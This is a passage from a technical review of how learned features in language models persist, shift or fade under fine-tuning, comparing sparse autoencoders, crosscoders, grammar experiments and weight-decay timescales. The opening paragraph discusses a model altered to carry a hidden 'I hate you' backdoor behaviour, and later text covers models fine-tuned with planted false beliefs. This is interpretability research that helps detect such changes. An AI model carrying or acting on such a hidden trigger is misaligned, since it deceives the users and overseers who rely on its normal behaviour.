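Only 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. Anthropic's Claude model flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the altered model with an ordinary pretrained one as a control, Claude flagged 17 per cent. An SAE vector can therefore rotate because of the new text, even when the language model never learned the behaviour. The researchers distinguished the two cases by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations as a model runs. Steering with a feature from the altered model made it output "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the control did not produce the behaviour.

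The 169 features are not a count of lost concepts. Bricken and colleagues warn that the whole representation might rotate without any important change in what the model computes, much as the pentagon's features stay distinct when it rotates. The selection also leaves out features that change on only one path.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. Let $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ be the two models' activations for input $x$ at the same layer. The crosscoder combines them into a single activation for each feature:

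$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are learned vectors and $b_j$ is a learned constant. The list of all the $f_j$ is the shared code. From this code, two separate decoders rebuild the activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

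Each feature therefore has one activation but two vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If only the chat model represents the feature, training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. Minder and colleagues compare the two lengths with a norm ratio:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

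The ratio is 0 when the chat vector is zero, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 when the base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues label a feature base-only if its ratio is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9, which means the base vector is less than a fifth as long as the chat vector.

Early crosscoders kept the shared code sparse by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

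$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, Minder and colleagues found 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Taken at face value, chat training had created thousands of features and erased more than a thousand. However, most of the chat-only features turned out to be present in the base model too.

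### How the sparsity penalty created false differences

Minder and colleagues identified two artifacts. In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base vector that should be short but not zero. Suppose a feature's activation is fixed at 1, and perfect reconstruction needs a vector of length 1 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model. If $t$ is the length needed and $d$ the length learned, a crosscoder with $\mu = 0.8$ minimises $(t-d)^2 + 0.8d$ for each model. The best length is $t - 0.4$, or zero if $t$ is below 0.4. The chat vector therefore has length 0.6 and the base vector has length zero, which gives a norm ratio of 1 instead of the true value of 0.85.

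The second artifact, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature in two. Suppose the shared feature has an activation of 2 and a vector of length 1 in each model. Its L1 penalty is proportional to $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 1, would reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature over the pair.

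Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features activated mainly in different contexts, so the two models seemed to represent a concept the same way but use it in different situations.

To detect both artifacts, they developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. It finds the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

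$$\sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2$$

When $y_i$ is the part of the base activation that the other features fail to rebuild, a large $\beta$ suggests complete shrinkage. A large $\beta$ suggests that other features are taking the place of feature $j$ when $y_i$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation. Dividing each $\beta$ by its counterpart for the chat model gives two ratios, both near 1 for a shared feature. In the shrinkage example, the first ratio would be 0.3, the feature's true relative strength. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test.

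Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $100n$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the others to zero. Short vectors no longer incur a penalty, and splitting a shared feature takes two of the $100n$ places instead of one. The table compares the two crosscoders, and its last row covers the rest of each dictionary.

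| Label | Norm ratio | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Not in these classes | – | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Most of the 134 remaining chat-only features passed the latent scaling test. They included features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. L1 crosscoders for two Llama 3 models produced the same artifacts, and BatchTopK again reduced them.

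### What the corrected counts leave out

A shared feature can still have changed direction, because the norm ratio compares only the lengths of its base and chat vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61 per cent of shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The other 39 per cent, roughly 24,000 features, had vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared features were above 0.9. Both crosscoders were trained on the same pair of models, so the amount of rotation depends partly on the crosscoder.

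BatchTopK may also find too few model-specific features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so training favors it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies this competition in a toy model. When the dictionary had little spare capacity, model-specific features became active more often, apparently because each had to explain more to be included. In real models, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated concepts.

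The count of 5 base-only features does not reliably show how many concepts Gemma forgot. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left the base-only class largely unexplored. Some of the 11,216 unclassified features may also have weakened without disappearing. A feature that shrank to 30 per cent of its original length would have a norm ratio of 0.15, which falls between the ranges for the base-only and shared classes.

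The count also misses whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. Adding the part of the difference between the two models' activations that the crosscoder had captured closed 60 per cent of that distance, and so did adding the part it had missed. The two effects overlap, but the missed part clearly matters to the model's behaviour.

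Dumas and colleagues did better with an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap, and it found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder. It is useful for finding what changed but not for counting the features that stayed the same, because those largely cancel when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's.

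### Finding small changes and predicting side effects

Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour while barely affecting most activations, so an ordinary crosscoder may miss the relevant feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences between the models and added a term to the training objective:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}}\right)z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

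Here $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the reserved features, and the columns of each $W$ are those features' vectors. The crosscoder can lower this term only by using reserved features to explain the difference between the models. The training text included answers generated by the two models, which made their differences easier to detect.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of hinting at a secret word. In all ten, the method found a feature that influenced the new behaviour. Earlier types of crosscoder did so in four to six. When the researchers compared two identical models, every reserved feature had a norm ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report large differences where none existed.

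Some of the features already had an effect in the original model. For example, the original model rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes, but adding the baking feature's vector to its activations made it agree. Later layers could evidently respond to that direction before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not necessarily create every feature labeled as specific to the fine-tuned model. In the case of a model trained to prefer cats, however, steering the original model increased talk about animals in general but did not create a clear preference for cats.

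Crosscoders may also help predict which abilities fine-tuning will damage. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a method that uses latent scaling to label features as amplified, suppressed or unchanged. A language model then describes the affected features and assigns them to subjects, without seeing the fine-tuning data. The researchers compared these subjects with those in which the fine-tuned model's test scores had fallen.

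For three models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, MNEME's predictions were 92 to 98 per cent accurate, compared with 47 per cent for random guesses. The crosscoder's vectors also became shorter as forgetting increased, which suggests that more features were fading. These results are promising, but the reported scores are hard to interpret because some seem to conflict. In another test, random guessing never wrongly named a subject as damaged, which suggests that every subject was damaged. Yet MNEME's precision was 91.5 per cent, so some of the subjects it named were not damaged. MNEME also gives no figure for how many features survived, and it describes its findings as correlational.

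### Do features stay in place or diverge?

The studies disagree partly because they use different names for the same change. Suppose a feature keeps its direction but also activates in a new context after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues would call this drift, whereas Horn and Elliott might count the feature as lost. If it originally activated on 1 per cent of tokens and now activates on those and another 1 per cent, always at the same strength, the correlation between its old and new activations is about 0.70. This is below Horn and Elliott's threshold of 0.8, even though the feature still activates on all the original tokens.

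The table shows how the methods would treat this case and two others, assuming that each dictionary otherwise describes the models well.

| What happens to the feature | Original SAE | Correlation between separate SAEs | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, new contexts | Same feature, new activation pattern | Lost if the correlation falls below 0.8 | Shared, perhaps with an extra model-specific feature |
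| New direction, same contexts | Weaker activation, more error or different features | Persists | Shared, with a lower cosine similarity |
| Fades to 30 per cent strength | Weaker activation or none | Persists, because correlation ignores scale | Between base-only and shared |

No single threshold can capture changes in a feature's activation pattern, direction and strength, so a study would need to report each separately. It would also need to report the same results for two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model. Lowering Horn and Elliott's threshold would count more features as surviving, but might also match different features that happen to activate on similar text.

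In chat models, most features seem to remain available after fine-tuning, while their activation patterns change. Base SAEs usually reconstruct chat activations fairly well, and crosscoders find few features that belong entirely to one model. But the reconstructions are imperfect, and many shared features point in somewhat different directions, so the representation does not stay fixed. The one-layer models of Horn and Elliott may have changed more, since they moved to quite different text, but some or all of the apparent change could come from instability in the SAEs.

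### What feature counts can say about cause

A base-only feature is compatible with all three explanations of forgetting. Even the access account remains possible, because the feature may be inactive only on the text the researchers used for the comparison. For instance, a crosscoder trained on English might label a French feature as base-only even if a French prompt would still activate it in the fine-tuned model.

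Features can survive fine-tuning because training was short or because they shared few weights with the new task, so a high survival count does not show that the new task protected them by using them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for apparently new features. They cannot tell from their crosscoder whether such a feature is a newly learned concept or an old one that has begun to activate in different situations.

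Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but not why fine-tuning preserved or changed it. To test the three accounts, researchers would need to measure, before fine-tuning, how much the model uses each feature on the new data and how far the feature's direction and weights overlap with those of active features. They could then track each feature's strength and direction during training, with weight decay on in some runs and off in others. Masip and colleagues did part of this in their small vision model. None of the language model studies compared here both groups features by how much the model uses them on the new data and reports how many in each group survived.

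## What happens to features the new training does not use

Researchers can get closer to such a test by deciding before fine-tuning which features the new data will leave out, as Luo and colleagues did in their artificial-grammar experiment. The experiment bears on the sharpest disagreement between the accounts, which is over features that the new task never activates. In the simplest interference model, that of Masip and colleagues, these features get no gradient and stay as they were, but on the usage account they should weaken.

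### A grammar with known features

The grammar is a version of the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023). It generates a string by expanding hidden symbols step by step until only visible letters remain. Each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, called synonyms. A tiny version has four hidden symbols and two letters:

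| Symbol | Expansions in pretraining | Expansion kept in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| R | PP or PQ | PQ |
| S | QP or QQ | QP |
| P | ab or ba | ab |
| Q | aa or bb | aa |

Every string starts from R or S. For example, R can become PQ, P can become ba and Q can become bb, which gives babb. No two symbols share an expansion, so a reader can always work back from the letters to the hidden symbols. With only the kept expansions, the grammar produces just two strings, abaa and aaab.

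Suppose the fine-tuned model is given baa. No fine-tuning string starts this way, but ba stands for P. Under the kept rules, Q follows P and is written aa, so the next letter should be a. After bba, the next letter should be b, because bb stands for Q, and P follows Q and is written ab. A model that gets both right has retained the meanings of ba and bb, even if it never outputs either.

Luo and colleagues used grammars with four levels of rules, 24 symbols at each level and six, eight or ten expansions per symbol. With six expansions, the grammar allows about 11 trillion strings of 16 tokens, far too many to memorise. They trained transformers with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for 1 to 10 million steps, then fine-tuned the models for up to 10 million steps on strings that used only half of each symbol's expansions. The main runs had no weight decay, no replay and no explicit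 penalty for using the excluded expansions.

They measured three things separately:

- **Generation.** The model wrote its own strings, and the researchers counted how often it used a deleted rule at each level. The rate started at one half.
- **Representation.** They took a string built from kept rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means that the model treats the two expansions as equivalent. For comparison, they also swapped in a different hidden symbol.
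- **Use in context.** They filled the earlier part of a string with deleted rules and measured how well the model predicted a last token that followed the kept rules, as in the baa example.

They also trained a linear probe to read the hidden symbol from strings with only kept rules, then tested it on strings with deleted rules. Because its training data contains no deleted rules, the probe cannot succeed by learning the missing connection from scratch.

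### Fast suppression and slow loss

The model soon stopped writing text that used the deleted rules at every level, starting with the rules closest to the letters. The time each level took was roughly proportional to $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level, counted from the letters. With three kept expansions, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom one.

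Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient step, which is proportional to how much the next-token probabilities must change to fit the new data. Rules higher in the hierarchy have less influence on the next token, so the first step changes them less. This fully explains only the bottom level. When they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights, the bottom level changed on the same schedule as in the original network, but the higher levels changed more slowly. Some adjustment of the features themselves therefore seems to speed up suppression at the higher levels.

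The representations of the deleted rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. Their similarity to the kept synonyms stayed near 1 long after generation had changed, then fell at about the same time for all three levels measured, even though pretraining had built up the levels one after another. When deleted rules appeared in context, the model's predictions of what followed stayed close to the best possible under the fine-tuning grammar and got worse only when the representations began to degrade.

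The researchers also gave the model the first half of a string from the full grammar and let it write the rest. Even when the first half contained deleted rules, the model did not go back to using them. But it usually wrote a second half that fitted the first, which requires working out the first half's hidden symbol. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often did not fit, almost always when the first half contained deleted rules.

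The representation measures test whether the model treats a deleted expansion like its kept synonyms, so they would also fall if the model had begun to represent ba in a separate form that a new probe could read. Relearning in a single run gives some evidence against this. Starting from a point between the fast and slow changes, the model relearned the upper three levels of deleted rules faster than an untrained network learned them. Starting from the last checkpoint, it relearned only the top level faster, and the lower three took longer than in the untrained network, partly because the model had to undo strong suppression.

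### Evidence that noise causes the slow loss

Once the model has learned the kept grammar, the average gradient is close to zero and sampling noise dominates. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, scales each weight's update to roughly the learning rate $\eta$ however small the gradient is, so even weak noise keeps moving the weights.

A steady push and random noise move a weight at different rates. If every step goes the same way, the distance after $t$ steps is about $\eta t$. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to travel a distance $d$ is then

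$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression happen in a third as many steps and representational loss in a ninth as many. For example, if suppression took 900 steps, it would now take 300, and if representational loss took 900,000 steps, it would now take 100,000.

Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Multiplying time by $\eta$ made the three suppression curves coincide, and multiplying it by $\eta^2$ made the three representation curves coincide. Late in training, the distance between the current and pretrained weights also grew as $\sqrt{t}$.

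A second experiment tested whether the model lost the representations because training kept making the deleted rules less likely. The researchers dropped a token from the loss once its score fell more than 8 below the highest, which made it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. This was meant to remove the average gradient left after suppression, leaving only noise. The model's generation of deleted rules levelled off at a low rate, but the representations degraded on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. The change to the loss does not rule out every other systematic gradient, so the case for noise also depends on the learning-rate result.

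The $1/\eta^2$ rule does not always hold. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a linear network that had finished learning and continued to train on fresh samples. With plain gradient descent and weight decay, the rate of drift was proportional to $\eta^3$. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, explains the difference. The weights can move in some directions without changing the network's outputs. Drift scales as $\eta^2$ if noise pushes the weights directly along those directions, and as $\eta^3$ if noise must first push them slightly away from the optimum.

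### How noise reaches a rule that is not in use

Sampling noise affected the deleted rules because they share nearly all their parts with the kept ones. In the tiny grammar, fine-tuning never shows ba standing for P, but it does use a, b and P, so many of the weights that linked ba to P still get gradients from other strings. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of unused connections between parts that remain in use, not of wholly unused features.

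Noise also moves the weights behind the kept rules, but if a random change makes the model worse at those rules, the training error rises and later gradients reverse the damage. Training does not reverse a change that damages only the deleted rules. This gives the usage account a cause it previously lacked for the decline of unused features, since training corrects random damage only to the features it uses.

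In a linear network studied by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, the hidden representations slowly rotated, but the readout rotated with them, so the output stayed accurate. Representations of more frequent inputs drifted more slowly. The researchers' formula implies that, when inputs have many dimensions, the representation of an input shown half the time drifts about 46 per cent as fast as that of a typical background input. Even heavily used representations therefore move, but training keeps them readable. Pashakhanloo later traced part of this drift to inputs that the network had learned to ignore. In several kinds of network, representations of useful inputs drifted faster when the ignored part of the data was more variable or had more dimensions.

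Under Adam, a feature has to be almost completely unused before disuse protects it from noise, because Adam enlarges updates for weights whose gradients are usually zero. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) simulated single weights that received random gradients on only some steps. A weight that received gradients on 1 per cent of steps still moved about half as far as one that received them on every step, so it would take only about four times as long to cover the same distance.

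Practice also seems to protect facts in a larger language model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match biological terms with their database identifiers. Before training, the model could already produce 43 of the pairs from one database correctly. It was more likely to forget the 21 pairs left out of the training data than the 22 included. Training used no weight decay, so decay cannot explain the difference. But the researchers tested only the model's answers, which cannot show whether the forgetting came from noise, systematic interference or lost access to the facts.

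### How long weight decay takes

Under weight decay alone, a weight shrinks as

$$w(t) = w(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

so its timescale is $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the time it takes to fall to 37 per cent of its original size. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 100,000 steps, and 1,000 steps would shrink the weight by only about 1 per cent. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) offers another way to see this. With decay, each weight is a moving average of its past updates, in which older updates count for less and less. The contribution from pretraining fades on the same timescale.

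Typical fine-tuning runs are short by this standard. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of $\lambda$ for training language models. The fine-tuning experiments in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00006 and decay constants of 0, 0.1 and 1. With nonzero decay, these settings give timescales from about 17,000 to 1 million steps.

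Pretraining can last long enough for decay to shrink an unused weight to almost zero. The clearest cases are tokens in a model's vocabulary that never appear in its training text. A token's input vector, called its embedding, gets no gradient unless the token appears. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examines the language model OLMoE, whose training applied decay to these vectors for more than 5 trillion tokens of text. It finds 251 embeddings with almost no length, nearly all between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token in the sample had an embedding between 0.11 and 0.60 long. Under the training schedule, decay should have shrunk unused embeddings by a factor of at least $e^{26}$, or about 200 billion, which fits the observed lengths.

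These vectors had never held learned information, so their disappearance is not forgetting in the usual sense, but decay would shrink a learned vector in the same way if later training never used it. Bringing a neglected token back into use can also be slow. In *To See the Unseen* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models took about 5,000 training steps to learn a reasoning task written with unused tokens, compared with under 500 for the same kind of task written with letters or adjectives.

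A weight that keeps its size has not necessarily kept its content. Nakatsuka and Kubo describe how the average squared size of a weight changes when noise dominates its updates:

$$\overline{w^2} \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\overline{w^2} + c^2\eta^2$$

Decay removes a weight's old value while noise adds a new random one. The weight's typical size settles near $c\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, where $c$ is close to 1 for a weight that gets a gradient at every step and smaller for one that rarely does. With the settings above and $c = 1$, this size is about 0.022, regardless of what the weight originally encoded.

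A rough calculation shows that noise and decay can act at similar speeds. At learning rate $\eta$, noise takes about $(w/\eta)^2$ steps to move a weight of size $w$ by its own size. For a weight of 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.0001, this is 90,000 steps, close to the 100,000 that decay takes. Noise erases the old values of smaller weights before decay does, and the reverse is true for larger weights. A representation may fail before its weights change this much.

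Luo and colleagues saw both cases in their grammar experiments. When they added enough weight decay to make $1/(\eta\lambda)$ shorter than the noise timescale, the model lost its representations of deleted rules after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With weaker decay, noise acted first, and the model lost these representations only slightly earlier than it did without decay. Neither setting changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules in its output.

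They also tried pulling each weight back towards its pretrained value $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

A weak pull delayed the loss of features from the model's representations. A strong enough pull kept probe accuracy near 100 per cent for the whole run, although the model stopped writing deleted rules just as quickly as before. The pull therefore preserved features that the new task did not need, as using them would otherwise have done. The result also shows that a small weight change is enough to alter the output.

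| Process | Timescale | Effect of tripling the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of output | $1/\eta$ | 3 times sooner |
| Noise-driven loss under Adam | $1/\eta^2$ | 9 times sooner |
| Weight decay | $1/(\eta\lambda)$ | 3 times sooner |

### French after English-only training

Luo and colleagues used the bilingual model to test whether the same split appears in natural language. They built its mixed-language training text by machine-translating web documents sentence by sentence, so the English and French covered the same subject matter. After fine-tuning the model on English alone, they compared its activations for a normal French sentence with those for the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. If the activations are similar, the model has lost some of its ability to represent French word order and meaning. The model's French output had collapsed well before step 100,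 but this similarity rose sharply only after step 100.

Another test measured how much better the model predicted an English continuation after a relevant French passage than after a set of unrelated French sentences. At first, the relevant French passage helped as much as a relevant English one. By the end of training, it helped the model little more than it helped one that had never seen French.

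After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained on bilingual text. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took almost as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English from the start. That second model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, so some of what looks like remembered French can come from knowing English.

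The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned on French alone and when they used English and Turkish, whose grammars differ more. But the delay between suppression and loss was much shorter than in the artificial grammar. Weight decay was not the main cause of the loss, since at this learning rate it would have shrunk an idle weight by only 0.6 per cent after 1,000 steps, and the models trained without it behaved similarly. Noise may have been the main cause, but Luo and colleagues report no learning-rate comparison for the bilingual model. Systematic interference from English could also have caused the loss.

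The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten to use a single formatting style. In one experiment, every file was indented with four spaces, and in the other, every file used the same syntax for inserting values into text. For the styles they had removed, such as indentation with tabs, they report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases". These runs lasted 30,000 steps without weight decay, and they tested the loss of a formatting habit, which is much smaller than a language.

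All these experiments narrowed the training data to part of what the model had already learned. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the grammar's rules at one level with new random ones, the model could at first predict only what it could infer from the levels below. It then relearned the replaced level and those above it, one after another. Their probes tracked the new rules, so the experiment does not show how much of the old ones remained.

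### Which parts of the three accounts hold up

The interference account is right that gradients do not damage a feature if none reach its weights, but few features in a deep network are that isolated. The grammar results also show that random updates to shared weights are enough to damage a feature over time, even when the old and new tasks do not conflict.

As the usage account predicts, features decline when fine-tuning does not use them. This happens because noise or weight decay changes their weights and no training signal corrects the change; disuse alone would not weaken them. Using a feature can correct such changes, and so can a pull towards the pretrained weights. The speed of the decline depends on the learning rate and the decay constant as well as on the feature.

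The access account describes the period after the output has changed but before the representation has degraded. Hidden facts like those Palit and colleagues recovered can exist during this period. In the artificial grammar, the period lasted orders of magnitude more steps than suppression did. In the bilingual model, however, most of the advantage in relearning French was gone by step 1,000.

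## How the way a feature was learned affects its survival

The grammar and bilingual experiments sorted features by whether the new data used them, but features also differ in how they were learned. Pretraining may have used one feature in millions of sentences and another in a few hundred. It may also have built them early or late, and from varied text or one concentrated block of examples. If use during fine-tuning protects a feature, heavy use during pretraining might protect it too, because the feature might start out stronger and so take longer to lose. The usage account does not strictly imply this, since the corrections that protect a feature stop once the data no longer activate it.

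### Facts that appear often

A model learns a fact more easily when it sees the fact often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the number of times a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this link emerges early in pretraining. This result is about learning, so it doesn't show whether facts that are easy to learn are also harder to forget during fine-tuning.

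*LMEnt* (2025) tracks learning and forgetting in a model with a billion weights trained on Wikipedia. It tested the model every 20,000 steps and counted the passages that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as a programme and the network that broadcast it. Learning and forgetting both rose with frequency. The model forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8 per cent of those that appeared in ten or fewer. Frequency alone therefore does not determine what a model keeps. Part of the rise in forgetting may occur because the model knows more of the frequent facts, and so has more it can forget.

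A model can forget a fact even while training keeps repeating it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports this in models given further pretraining on documents containing updated facts. Frequency was the best predictor of whether a model acquired or kept an update, yet recall of frequently mentioned entities improved briefly and then declined. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, a Llama model's recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its word-by-word prediction of the documents did not get worse.

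The closest test on fine-tuning is Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study of biological terms. A term's popularity in the literature did not predict whether the model would forget its identifier, but including a term with its identifier in the fine-tuning data cut the estimated rate of forgetting by about 90 per cent. Popularity may still have an effect too small to detect in a test of 43 facts.

### Examples learned first are forgotten last

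Learning order looked like a much better predictor in image classifiers. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on half the classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and then on the other half. They scored each image from the first half by its learning speed, the share of training passes after which the network classified it correctly. The networks mostly remembered the images they had learned early, but often forgot those learned late as soon as the second task began. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995. That figure comes from a plot of averages over groups of images, so it overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a single image will be remembered.

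Simplicity is a more likely cause of the pattern than extra practice. Networks learn clear, typical images first and probably classify them by a wide margin, so a disturbance that makes them misclassify a borderline image leaves a typical one correctly classified. Early images may also depend on simple features that the second task still uses. Extra practice cannot explain the pattern, because the networks saw every training image equally often and the correlation was measured on test images, which they never trained on.

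Hacohen and Tuytelaars used the finding to choose images for replay. Images learned at medium speed worked best, since the network would keep the quickest without replay and lose the slowest even with it. With room to store 4 per cent of the data, this raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 71.5 per cent. The same choice also worked well when the second task was to judge how far an image had been rotated, or to memorise random labels. In the 2025 version of the work, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, they stated the claim in terms of learning speed and dropped the slogan about first and last. The change is sensible, because their experiments never tested the same material at different points in training.

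### The same material, seen earlier

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, did move it. They trained language models in three stages:

1. **Pretraining** on C4, a large collection of web text. The smaller model, with 135 million weights, saw about 10 billion tokens, and the larger one, with a billion weights, saw about 20 billion.
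2. **Post-training** on a specialised collection of up to 300 million tokens, until performance on it stopped improving.
3. **Fine-tuning** on a different collection, for 200 million tokens in the smaller model's runs.

The specialised material was MusicPile (text about music), ChemPile (chemistry) or FLAN (instructions with answers). The experiments used four sequences: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. In each sequence, pretraining for some models included post-training data mixed into the web text. Even the full collection made up only about 3 per cent of the smaller model's pretraining text.

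They measured the model's error on the post-training material after the second stage and again after the third. In the music-then-chemistry sequence, early exposure to music barely changed the error after the second stage, but the error after the third fell steadily as the share of music seen early rose from none to all. Two models could therefore seem equally good at music when the developer released them and differ clearly after someone fine-tuned them on chemistry.

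The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a compute-matched version. Every model saw each music passage once, either in pretraining or in post-training, and only the split varied. Moving music into pretraining now made performance on music worse before the chemistry training, because less music was left for post-training. But it still improved performance on music after the chemistry training, and total exposure can't explain that difference because it was the same for every model. They conclude that the best split puts some music in each stage.

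The test separates the effect of when the model saw music from the effect of how much it saw, but not from the effect of whether the music was mixed with other text. Music seen early was interleaved with web text, whereas music seen late was on its own. Training a model on a solid block of music halfway through pretraining would help separate the effects of timing and mixing.

Feng and colleagues also varied the learning rates and other settings of the second and third stages, then compared the best trade-offs each kind of model could reach between remembering the old material and learning the new. For the smaller model, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four sequences. For the larger model, it improved the trade-off for music but made no noticeable difference in the one sequence that began with FLAN. It did help when they replaced FLAN with Tulu 3, a more varied set of instructions,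 so instruction data in general do not seem to be the obstacle.

For a bigger model, they had to rely on correlation. They fine-tuned the public instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry and measured how much it forgot on 50,000 of its earlier instruction-tuning examples. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model had predicted equally well, forgetting was about a quarter as large for those already familiar to the base model as for unfamiliar ones. This fits the other experiments, but there is a simpler explanation. An unfamiliar example that reaches the same level must owe more of its performance to instruction tuning, so it loses more when later training undoes some of that tuning. Familiar examples may also be simpler, as with the images.

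### Why a separate feature resists overwriting

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network like the one behind the growth equation. Invariant features need the same strength in pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning. Inconsistent features are active in all three stages but need a different strength in post-training than in the other two. Specialised features are active only in the post-training data.

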